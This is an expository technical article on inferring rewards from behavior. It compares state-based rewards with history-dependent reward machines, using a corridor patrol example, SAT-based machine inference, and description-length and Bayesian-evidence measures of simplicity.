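# Simplicity priors for choosing between state-based and history-dependent explanations of behavior

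## State-based and history-dependent rewards, and how rewards are inferred from behavior

A reward function assigns numbers to what an agent does and encounters, with higher numbers for what the agent has reason to seek. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting over many steps, uses reward functions to define tasks. An observer can also use them to explain behavior, by looking for a reward that would make sense of an agent's actions. Often more than one kind of reward fits. A night guard who walks to the east gate may value being there, or may be alternating between the gates and have visited the west gate last. The first reward depends only on the guard's present position, while the second also depends on where the guard has been. An obvious way to choose between them is to prefer the simpler explanation, but this requires a definition of "simpler" for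 rewards.

### Markov decision processes and two kinds of reward

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

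A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns each action a probability that may depend on the whole history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ. Under a stationary policy, these probabilities depend only on the current state sₜ. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

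A finite MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. History-dependent policies may match its return but cannot exceed it, because two histories that end in the same state leave the agent facing the same future. Martin Puterman's standard proof starts with policies that may vary over time and then shows that a stationary one is sufficient. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) recounts this proof and then checks a finite version by computer.

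That argument relies on the reward being state-based. A state-based (Markovian) reward depends only on the current state and action, or on the current transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) likewise allows rewards to be functions of a state, a state-action pair or a state-action-state triple, but not of history. A history-dependent (trajectory-based) reward may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions so far. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a state-action sequence of any finite length and returns a number.

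Every state-based reward is a special case of a history-dependent one. Given a state-based reward R, define a history-dependent reward H by

H(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = R(sₜ, aₜ).

Any state-based reward R can be written as a history-dependent reward H that depends only on the last state-action pair and equals R at every step of every trajectory. A history-dependent reward cannot be written as a state-based one if it assigns different values to two histories that end in the same state and action, because a state-based reward has a single value for that pair. For any state-based reward, some history-dependent reward therefore explains behavior equally well, so goodness of fit alone can never favor the state-based class.

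Interest in history-dependent rewards goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), which argued that people often want to reward behavior that extends over time, and that a reward on the current state fits such behavior poorly. The paper assigned values to formulas of a temporal logic, a language for describing sequences with operators such as "always" and "since". A follow-up by the same authors, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), mentions a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. Only the earlier order makes the delivery worth rewarding, and the delivery itself may look the same whether or not anyone ordered the item.

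### Inferring a reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Ng and Russell (2000) first formalized the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any reward that reproduces the behavior is enough to imitate a demonstrator, but understanding the demonstrator's preferences requires the inferred reward to match the real one. The choice between a state-based and a history-dependent explanation matters most when the goal is to understand those preferences.

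Any IRL method also needs an assumption about how the agent gets from a reward to actions. The map from rewards to policies is the planner, and strictly speaking it is a second unknown, though most methods fix it in advance. Some assume that the agent is optimal. A common and more forgiving assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, which allows for mistakes and makes costly mistakes rare. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent then chooses a with probability

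P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The parameter β sets the agent's precision. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes closer and closer to optimal. The formula turns IRL into a statistical problem: multiplying the probabilities of the recorded choices shows how likely the demonstrations are under any candidate reward.

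Even with a fixed planner, many rewards fit the same behavior, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the optimal policies of an MDP. Under the Boltzmann formula, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell from behavior alone whether an agent cares more about the reward or makes fewer mistakes.

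Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Take any function Φ on states and replace r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains in the return, and it is the same for every policy, so shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. This result dates from 1999, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends it to other planners. Shaping also leaves Boltzmann-rational behavior unchanged, because it lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in s, and the resulting common factor cancels when the action probabilities are normalized.

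All of these rival rewards are state-based. Behavior is already not enough to narrow them down to one, and allowing history-dependent rewards adds more candidates.

### A patrol that needs memory

Suppose a corridor C joins two rooms, A and B. From C an agent can step into either room, and from a room it can only return to C. The agent patrols in the order A, C, B, C, A, C, B and so on. It has a choice only at C, where it goes to the room it did not just visit. Its policy is not stationary on the three locations, because it takes different actions at C at different times.

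No reward on the three locations makes this patrol the only optimal behavior. To see why, treat each visit to a room as a round trip from C. Let x be the discounted reward for going to A and back, that is, the reward for the step from C to A plus γ times the reward for the step from A to C. Let y be the same quantity for B. Each round trip takes two steps, so an agent that starts at C earns

z₀ + γ²z₁ + γ⁴z₂ + …,

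where each z equals x if the agent chose A on that trip and y if it chose B. If x is larger than y, the best plan is to choose A every time. If y is larger, the best plan is B every time. The patrol uses both rooms, so it can be optimal only when x = y, and then every sequence of rooms earns the same. Shuttling between C and A forever is as good as patrolling, and so is tossing a coin at every visit to C.

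The general theorem implies the same result without the arithmetic. Any state-based reward on the three locations has a stationary optimal policy, and the patrol is not stationary, so some stationary policy always does at least as well as the patrol. Abel and colleagues found a similar tie among stationary policies. In a small environment with four deterministic policies, any state-based reward that makes three of them optimal makes the fourth optimal too.

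The patrol also shows why demonstrations have to record what came before each action. If an observer keeps only state-action pairs, the data for C contain as many turns towards A as towards B, and the patrol looks the same as choosing by coin toss. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, therefore attach to every recorded action the sequence of observations that preceded it. Once the previous room is recorded, the turns at C are perfectly predictable.

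### Reward machines and augmented states

A reward that singles out the patrol has to depend on the last room visited. Reward machines can express such a reward compactly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* as finite-state machines that take events in the environment as input and output rewards. Their examples include a longer patrol through four marked locations in an office. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) used the same task in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* and called the machine's memory states "nodes", which distinguishes them from the environment's states.

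The corridor needs two nodes, "A last" and "B last". The machine reads each location as the agent enters it:

| Current node | Location entered | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A last | A or C | A last | 0 |
| A last | B | B last | 1 |
| B last | B or C | B last | 0 |
| B last | A | A last | 1 |

Suppose an agent starts in room A with the machine in state "A last". It gets a reward of 0 for stepping into C and 1 for continuing to B. If it turns back to A instead, it gets 0 and the machine's state doesn't change.

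Under this reward, the patrol is the only optimal behavior. Let V be the value of standing at C and patrolling from then on. The agent earns 1 immediately and returns to C two steps later with the same prospects, so V = 1 + γ²V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ²). A single wrong turn earns 0 and also returns the agent to C two steps later, so its value is γ²V, which is 1 less than V for any discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the correct turn has a value of about 5.26 and the wrong one about 4.26. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 would turn correctly about 99.3% of the time.

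Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine with one node, which has no memory, can represent any state-based reward. Adding nodes gives the machine limited memory. It can distinguish histories only by the node they lead to, and because it has finitely many nodes, it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) later gave a fuller account, in which each node has its own state-based reward function and history affects the reward only by determining which function applies.

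Pairing each environment state with the machine's current node produces an augmented state. The model over these augmented states is the product of the MDP and the machine, and it is also an MDP. The environment state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the new node is determined by the previous node and the environment state just entered. Any policy for the product earns the same expected return as it does in the original environment with the machine attached.

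For the corridor, an augmented state is a pair (location, last room), where a room the agent is standing in counts as the last one visited. Three locations and two possible last rooms give six pairs, but only four can occur: (A, A), (B, B), (C, A) and (C, B). The reward depends on history when the states are the three locations, but it is state-based on these four augmented states. It is 1 for heading to B from (C, A), 1 for heading to A from (C, B), and 0 for everything else. The patrol also becomes a stationary policy.

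This conversion dates from the start of the literature on history-dependent rewards. The 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues gave an algorithm that turns a decision process with temporal-logic rewards into an equivalent MDP by splitting each original state according to the parts of its history that matter. Their logic can also express the patrol reward. The agent is rewarded when it is in B and, as of the previous step, had been in A at some point and not in B since, and likewise with the rooms swapped. Gaon and Brafman (2019) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that information can always be added to the state in this way, except in pathological cases. Their example is a robot whose reward for making coffee depends on whether someone has asked for it. Without a state variable for open orders, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never.

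More than one reward can therefore explain the patrol. A state-based reward on the three locations fits if x = y, but it fits every other sequence of rooms just as well. The two-node machine singles out the patrol but needs an extra node and rules for moving between nodes. If the observer had started with four states, the machine's reward would have counted as state-based. The observer can also learn a history-dependent candidate from behavior. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show how to learn reward machines without seeing any rewards, event labels or nodes. When rewards of both kinds fit what an agent does, can the observer use simplicity to choose between them, whether simplicity means a short description, high Bayesian evidence or a prior that favors small machines?

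## What behavior reveals about memory before any preference for simplicity

An observer can discard candidate rewards that predict the wrong behavior without asking which reward is simpler. How many the observer can discard depends on the planner. If the observer knows that the agent plans optimally, perhaps with a known amount of randomness, the observer can sometimes prove that no state-based reward explains the agent's behavior. The problem is much harder when the planner is unknown.

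### Tasks that no state-based reward can express

No state-based reward singles out the corridor patrol, which is not a stationary policy. Abel and colleagues proved that state-based rewards cannot express some tasks even when every policy considered is stationary. They found an environment and an inexpressible task for each of three ways of describing tasks: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

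One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the robot's cell, and the acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". No state-based reward makes these four policies better than all the others. This is easiest to see if the four have to be optimal from every cell. Every direction is then an optimal choice in every cell, so a robot that turns at every step also acts optimally. A history-dependent reward can rule this out if it gives 1 for every move that repeats the previous one.

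A robot that goes left on every run gives no evidence that its choice in a cell depends on how it got there, because a reward for moving left explains its behavior completely. To get that evidence, the observer needs several runs in which the robot crosses the same cell in different directions, going straight each time.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these results are counterexamples and do not give general conditions for when a state-based reward exists. However, Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether one exists in any particular finite case. For each policy, it computes how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. A linear program can then look for rewards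 under which the acceptable policies tie with one another and beat the rest by some margin. It only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because changing one state at a time can turn any bad policy into an optimal one, with an improvement at each step, and the last bad policy before the optimal one is always one of these neighbors. If no positive margin is possible, no state-based reward expresses the task.

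Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some sets had no state-based reward that expressed them, and the share of such sets grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But the algorithm takes a list of acceptable stationary policies as its input, and an observer starts with only one agent's behavior, which may depend on history.

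### From different choices to different nodes

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) starts from the agent's behavior. In its setting, the observer knows the environment and a label for each state, such as the name of the room a cell is in. The agent's reward comes from a reward machine that takes these labels as input. The agent knows the machine's current node, but the observer sees neither the nodes nor the rewards.

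Their planner maximizes the discounted sum of rewards plus a bonus at each step, equal to a constant λ times the entropy of the policy in the current state. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The resulting behavior gives every action some probability and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1/λ, except that the long-run values include future entropy bonuses.

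Because the nodes are hidden, the observer cannot write the agent's policy as a function of state and node. Shehab and colleagues therefore replace the node with σ, the sequence of labels so far. Their prefix tree policy π(a | s, σ) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s after the label sequence σ. If u(σ) is the node that the machine reaches after reading σ, then

π(a | s, σ) = π*(a | s, u(σ)),

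where π* is the agent's own policy on augmented states.

The whole method rests on a lemma that follows from this equation. If two label sequences lead to the same node, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the agent must behave identically after them in any given state. Therefore, if the agent's action probabilities in some state s differ after σ and σ′, the two sequences must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. In the corridor, the sequences "A, C" and "B, C" both end at C, but the patrolling agent goes on to B after the first and to A after the second, so the machine must have at least two nodes.

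The converse of the lemma is false. An agent may behave identically after two sequences that lead to different nodes, so identical behavior never proves that the sequences lead to the same node.

To find a machine that satisfies all the negative examples, Shehab and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical constraints. For a machine with n nodes, each variable states whether a given label leads from one given node to another. The search then runs as follows:

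1. Start with n = 1.
2. Require every label to lead from every node to exactly one node, and require the two sequences in each negative example to end at different nodes.
3. If the solver finds no solution, add a node and try again.
4. Once a structure fits, use ordinary IRL on the augmented states to find its rewards.

An optional constraint keeps a machine in the same state when the same label repeats, which suits tasks where the time spent in a room does not matter.

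A single negative example rules out n = 1 without any prior. Larger machines would usually fit too, so behavior sets only a minimum number of nodes, and stopping at the first n that works is already a mild preference for simplicity. A prior on machine structure makes that kind of preference explicit.

### How much history is enough

The search cannot always recover the true machine, even with unlimited data. Shehab and colleagues define two reward machines as policy-equivalent, relative to a labeled environment, if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. Machines that give the same rewards for the same label sequences are policy-equivalent, but so are many machines that give different rewards. Differences in parts of a machine that the environment never activates also don't affect equivalence. They call a machine minimal if no policy-equivalent machine has fewer nodes.

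Shehab and colleagues proved that label sequences of length up to |S|·u² are enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. Their proof runs the true machine and a candidate machine side by side in the same environment. Each situation consists of an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate, so there are at most |S|·u² situations. Any longer sequence must repeat a situation, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same place. Therefore, if a long pair of sequences contradicts the candidate, a short pair does too.

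Their patrol task has 16 grid cells in four rooms, which the agent should visit in the order A, B, C, D. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but in practice sequences of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines, all of them the true one with its nodes renamed. The starting node has a fixed name, and the other three can swap names in six ways. At length 6 there were 168,341 negative examples. The constraint on repeated labels reduced them to 7,264 and cut the solver's time from about seven seconds to under one.

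The layout of the environment also matters. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway H between the rooms, the shortest label sequence that reached the last node grew from ABC to AHBHC, and they recovered the machine from sequences of length 9.

An observer can tell that a short depth is enough by listing every solution with the maximum number of nodes. If they are all policy-equivalent, more data cannot change the answer, because the true machine is among them. But this check, like the bound, depends on the limit u. Without a limit, no finite depth is enough, since an agent could patrol in one order for its first thousand rounds and then reverse direction. The observer has to assume a limit on memory because they cannot infer one from any finite record of behavior.

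### A distinction that the smallest machine loses

Machines that are policy-equivalent can still differ in ways that matter. Another experiment by Shehab and colleagues used three colored blocks in three piles, with 60 possible arrangements. A robot moves the top block of one pile to another. In the simpler task, the robot had to produce three arrangements a, b and c in order. Sequences of length 9 were enough to recover the true three-node machine, up to renaming.

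In the harder task, the robot should produce a and then b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. If it succeeds, the machine moves to a success node and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the robot passes through d, it gets a reward of 0.2 immediately, and the machine moves to a failure node, where the reward is 0 forever. The true machine therefore has four nodes, for the start, "a done", success and failure.

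Nothing the robot does in the success node or the failure node affects its later rewards, so the planner chooses uniformly at random in both. A robot that went from a to b by a permitted route then acts exactly like one that went through d on the way, so no negative example separates the two nodes. With sequences of length 8, the solver found more than 1,000 machine structures that fit when allowed up to four nodes, but only one, up to renaming, with three nodes. This smallest machine has one node fewer than the true one and merges success with failure.

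The merged machine can still produce the right behavior before the task ends. Shehab and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when it begins. A three-node machine can give a single reward of 10 for reaching b, 0.2 for passing through d, and nothing afterwards. The robot then has the same reasons to avoid d as before. But the machine no longer records whether a robot that has finished is succeeding forever or has failed for good. Imitating the robot doesn't require that information, but it is the main fact about how well things are going for the robot.

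Real observers also must estimate the prefix tree policy from a limited number of demonstrations, so some apparent differences in behavior are due to chance. Shehab and colleagues handle this with confidence bounds and a version of the solver that can violate some constraints for a penalty. In the simpler stacking task, 1,000 simulated demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 possible structures, 5,000 left four, and a million left only the true structure under its two namings.

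In the task with the forbidden arrangement, four solutions remained after 1,000 demonstrations, and four still remained after a million. They amounted to two structures, one of which stays in the same node when the robot passes through the forbidden arrangement, as if that had no lasting effect. Demonstrations in which the robot later returned to an earlier arrangement would be evidence against this structure, but they are rare because the robot moves at random after the forbidden arrangement.

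### Unknown labels and chosen queries

In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues removed the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The observer sees only the sequence of states, and the solver must infer which states share a label as well as how the machine's nodes connect. The lemma still holds, with state histories in place of label sequences, and so does the bound of |S|·u².

Without labels, the solver has much more history to search. In the four-room patrol, histories of length 9 produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. The solver used a random sample of them and recovered both the rooms and the machine. It found 36 solutions, which differed only in the names of the nodes and labels.

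Most of those histories were redundant, so Shehab and colleagues also let the observer choose which ones to examine. The observer starts with all the machines that fit short histories, then looks for pairs of longer histories that lead to the same node in some candidates and to different nodes in others, ideally with an even split. For the best pairs, the observer checks how the agent would act after each history. If the agent acts differently, every candidate in which both histories lead to the same node is wrong. If it acts the same way, the observer can't rule out any candidates, because different nodes can produce the same actions.

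For the patrol, this procedure began with 1,152 candidates at length 6. When it used 200 of the candidates to choose its queries, it reached the correct set of 36 by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Random queries still left an average of 378 candidates. The non-random queries needed about 292,000 negative examples, and total computing time was about half that of the exhaustive method.

This kind of experiment suits a robot whose policy the observer can query after any history, but recordings of an animal contain only the histories it produced.

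### Why the evidence runs one way

With the entropy bonus, there is an exact test for state-based rewards. Any such reward produces a stationary policy, so a single negative example refutes all of them at once. Conversely, any stationary policy π that gives every action some probability has a state-based reward that produces it:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s).

To check this, suppose that every state has a long-run value of zero, counting both rewards and entropy bonuses. The planner then chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(R(s, a)/λ), which is π(a | s). The value of a state is λ log Σₐ exp(R(s, a)/λ) = λ log Σₐ π(a | s) = λ log 1 = 0, as supposed. Under this planner, a state-based reward can therefore explain the agent's policy exactly when the policy is stationary.

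No comparable test exists for history-dependent rewards, because they include every state-based reward. Stationary behavior does not even rule out rewards that really do depend on history.

Take an agent in the corridor that always goes to A. A state-based reward of 1 for entering A explains it. Now apply potential shaping to the augmented states, with a potential of 1 on the node "B last" and 0 on "A last". With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

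| Current node | Location entered | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A last | A | 1 |
| A last | B | 0.9 |
| A last | C | 0 |
| B last | A | 0 |
| B last | B or C | −0.1 |

Going from C to A now gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which room the agent visited last, so the reward is history-dependent on the three locations, but the behavior stays the same. If the agent visited A last, going from C to A has a long-run value of about 5.26 and going to B has a value of about 4.26. If it visited B last, the values are about 4.26 and 3.26. The difference is 1 in both cases, so a Boltzmann-rational agent goes from C to A with the same probability whatever its history. Other potentials on the nodes give other history-dependent rewards that produce the same behavior, and a similar construction works for any stationary behavior.

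Behavior can rule out every state-based reward, but stationary behavior is always consistent with some history-dependent reward. An observer who sees no sign of memory and concludes that the reward is state-based is therefore relying on something besides the behavior, usually a preference for the simpler explanation.

### Ties, deadlines and hidden state

Behavior can refute state-based rewards only if the planner responds to each reward in exactly one way. Shehab and colleagues note that the entropy bonus makes the optimal policy unique. Without the bonus, an optimal agent can choose between tied actions however it likes, including by consulting its history. Every action ties under a reward of zero, so even the patrol is optimal, and no behavior can refute state-based rewards if the observer assumes only optimality.

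One remedy is to require a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives. Abel and colleagues do this by requiring a minimum gap in value between policies that should not tie, which excludes the zero reward. The other remedy is to assume a rule for ties. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability, so the zero reward predicts a fair coin toss at every visit to C. Twenty turns in strict alternation would then have a probability of about one in a million. No other state-based reward does better, since each one fixes a single probability of turning to A. The two-node machine with β = 5 gives the same twenty turns a probability of about 0.87. A finite record therefore can't conclusively refute state-based rewards, but it can provide evidence of memory, which is strong after twenty alternating turns and weak after two or three.

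A deadline can also make an agent appear to use memory. Suppose the agent starts at C with three steps, and gets 1 for entering A and 3 for stepping from B back to C. The best plan is to go to B, return to C and then enter A, for a total of 4. The agent chooses differently on its two visits to C, even though the reward is state-based, because with one step left it has no time to go to B and back. An observer who treated the two visits as a negative example would wrongly infer a second node.

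The solution is to include the number of remaining steps in the state, which in practice means comparing only histories of equal length. The patrol's behavior still depends on history under this stricter test. If one run starts in A and another in B with the same deadline, both agents are at C after one step with the same amount of time left, but they turn towards opposite rooms, so the deadline cannot explain the difference.

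Hidden state is harder to handle. The observer may have left out something the agent can see, such as a lamp at C that shows which room to check next. The reward may then depend only on the current location and lamp, and look history-dependent only because the observer's record is incomplete. Any refutation of state-based rewards therefore applies only to a particular list of states. Abel and colleagues fix that list in advance and note that allowing history-based rewards raises the question of whether the state space must change too.

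The agent itself may also be unable to see everything. Suppose parcels arrive at random in A and B, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it collects, and it cannot see into either room from C. The room it visited less recently is more likely to contain a parcel, so its best plan is to alternate. The reward depends only on whether the room the agent enters contains a parcel, so it is state-based when defined on the full state of the environment. Yet the agent patrols exactly as it would under the two-node reward machine.

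Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent may need memory. It may need to infer what it cannot see, or it may need to track its progress through a task. Their method addresses the second and assumes that the agent sees the environment's state. Without that assumption, the turns at C still prove that the agent's policy depends on the last room visited, but not that its reward does.

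## Description length, Bayesian evidence and structural priors as measures of simplicity

Stationary behavior never rules out history-dependent rewards, so an observer who prefers a state-based reward needs a way to measure simplicity. Description length counts the bits needed to write down a reward, plus the bits needed to write down the behavior given that reward. Bayesian evidence is the probability of the behavior under a whole class of rewards. A structural prior makes some forms of reward more probable than others before the observer sees any data. All three use the same arithmetic, in which a probability P corresponds to −log₂ P bits.

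### Probabilities as code lengths

Suppose an observer wants to record which of four rewards explains an agent, and uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where each one ends. This is a prefix code. Short codewords in such a code are scarce, because once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies Kraft's inequality:

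Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

For the four codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The terms are positive and add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Conversely, given any probabilities P(x), the lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits, satisfy the inequality, so a prefix code with those lengths exists. Rounding adds at most one bit for a whole record. Grünwald ignores it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* and treats code lengths and probabilities as interchangeable. A probability of 1/2 corresponds to 1 bit, 1/4,096 to 12 bits, and 0.99 to 0.0145 bits.

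Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A code therefore cannot make every reward simple.

### Two-part description length and structural priors

The two-part description length of a reward R and demonstrations D is

L(R) + L(D | R), where L(D | R) = −log₂ P(D | R).

The observer prefers the reward with the smallest total description length. P(D | R) comes from the planner, for example the Boltzmann formula, and covers only the agent's choices. The environment's transitions take the same number of bits to encode under every reward, so they do not affect the comparison.

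Grünwald argues that −log₂ P(D | R) is the only reasonable code length for the data D given a hypothesis R, but finds no such rule for L(R), the length of the hypothesis itself. The same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a long one in another.

For the corridor patrol, one simple code lists the parts of a reward machine in order. It allows only rewards of 0 and 1, and it writes whole numbers in Grünwald's standard code, which uses 1 bit for the number 1 and 3 bits for the number 2.

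| Part of the description | Bits with one node | Bits with two nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 1 | 3 |
| Starting node | 0 | 1 |
| Next node, for each node and location | 0 | 6 |
| Reward, for each node and location | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 16 |

A one-node machine is a state-based reward, so the patrol's memory adds 12 bits to the description length in this code. Used as a prior, the code makes any particular two-node machine 4,096 times less probable than any particular state-based reward.

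The code is thus also a structural prior that penalizes nodes. Other structural priors penalize other features. For example, a prior could give each transition a probability of 3/4 of being a self-loop, which leaves the machine in the same node, and 1/4 of being a switch. A self-loop then takes 0.415 bits to encode and a switch takes 2. The patrol machine has four self-loops and two switches, so its transitions take 5.66 bits instead of 6. Topper and colleagues use a structural prior in their extension of Bayesian IRL to reward machines.

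### The patrol in bits

Under the best state-based reward for the patrol, each turn at C is a fair coin toss, which takes 1 bit to encode. With β at about 4.6, the two-node machine gives each correct turn a probability of 0.99, which takes 0.0145 bits. After 12 correct turns, the total description length is 16 bits for the state-based reward and 16.17 for the machine. After 13 turns, the totals are 17 and 16.19, and the machine has the shorter description from then on.

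If all the turns are correct, each extra bit needed to specify the memory delays this point by about one turn. A memory that took 6 bits to specify would give the shorter description from the 7th turn, and one that took 24 bits would do so from the 25th.

Noise makes more difference. If the agent really does break the pattern once in 100 turns, each wrong turn costs −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits, and the average rises to 0.081 bits a turn. The machine is then ahead, on average, from the 14th turn. In general, if a share q of the turns alternate and the machine predicts them with probability q, its average cost per turn is

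h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A memory that costs m bits is worth having, on average, after m/(1 − h(q)) turns. The last four columns of this table give the first turn at which the history-dependent reward is ahead on average:

| Turns that alternate | Average bits per turn | Memory costs 6 bits | 12 bits | 24 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.081 | 7 | 14 | 27 | 109 |
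| 90% | 0.469 | 12 | 23 | 46 | 189 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 530 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 207 | 414 | 827 | 3,443 |

Doubling the penalty for memory roughly doubles the number of turns needed to overcome it. When q is already close to 50%, halving its distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of turns. Observers who differ over whether the penalty for a memory should be 12 bits or 24 will soon agree about a strict patrol, but may disagree for hundreds of turns about a weak tendency to alternate.

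In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) likewise write a predictor's total description length as a fixed length plus a length per observation. The best choice therefore moves from simple, crude predictors to complex, accurate ones as data accumulate. The researchers found that neural networks trained to classify images of digits switched between features in the predicted order.

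If an agent tosses a fair coin at C, its data quickly count against the patrol machine, which would need an average of 3.33 bits a turn. But a two-node machine that gives the same rewards in both nodes predicts a coin toss, as the state-based reward does, so it stays exactly 12 bits behind however long the record gets. The case against memory therefore never exceeds the 12 bits that the observer put into the code, whereas the case for it can grow without limit.

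### Kolmogorov complexity

One way to avoid choosing a code by hand is to allow every possible program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose language, that outputs x. The ideal version of the two-part rule picks the hypothesis P that minimizes K(P) − log₂ P(D). No algorithm can compute K for every object, so in practice an observer must use a more limited code.

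K also depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for an object differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. Grünwald notes that the choice of language is therefore unimportant for long data sequences but important for short ones. A longer record doesn't help if two rewards fit the behavior equally well, because more demonstrations add the same number of bits to both totals. If the constant is larger than 12 bits, changing the language could then reverse the ranking however many demonstrations are added.

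### Bayesian evidence and its automatic penalty

The Bayesian evidence for a class M of rewards is the average probability that its members give to the demonstrations:

P(D | M) = Σ P(R | M) P(D | R),

where the sum runs over all rewards R in M and P(R | M) is the prior within the class. In bits, the evidence is −log₂ P(D | M). If the two-part code for the class uses the same prior, so that L(R) = −log₂ P(R | M), its best total corresponds to the largest single term in the sum. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so the evidence never needs more bits than the two-part code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves the same inequality, up to a constant, for the prior 2^(−K).

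The difference matters in IRL because many rewards produce the same behavior. In the corridor code, swapping the names of the two nodes gives a second description of the patrol machine. Setting the reward for every entry into C to 1 instead of 0 gives two more, because it adds the same amount to every round trip. A two-part code uses bits to choose among these four descriptions, although the behavior cannot distinguish them. The evidence sums over all four, which saves at least 2 bits. The state-based side gains too, because four of the eight one-node rewards reward A and B equally and therefore predict a fair coin toss.

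Bayesian evidence also penalizes flexible classes without any explicit preference for simplicity. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden rule pairs each of 16 inputs with a different output. The narrow class contains the 16 rules that shift every input by the same amount, and the wide class contains all 16! possible pairings. Both classes give the first observation a probability of 1/16. If the second observation fits the same shift, the narrow class gives it a probability of 1 and the wide class gives it 1/15. After three observations that fit one shift, the evidence favors the narrow class by a factor of 15 × 14 = 210, or 7.7 bits, although the wide class also contains that shift.

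The physicist David MacKay popularized this effect in the early 1990s. According to *It's all in your head* (2026), he explained that complicated models spread their predictions over many possible data sets, so they give less probability to the one that occurs.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. The researchers trained a transformer to predict symbols in sequences where each symbol depended on either a short or a long run of earlier symbols. On new sequences of the short kind, the transformer used only the most recent symbol, although a rule using more of the earlier symbols could have fit equally well.

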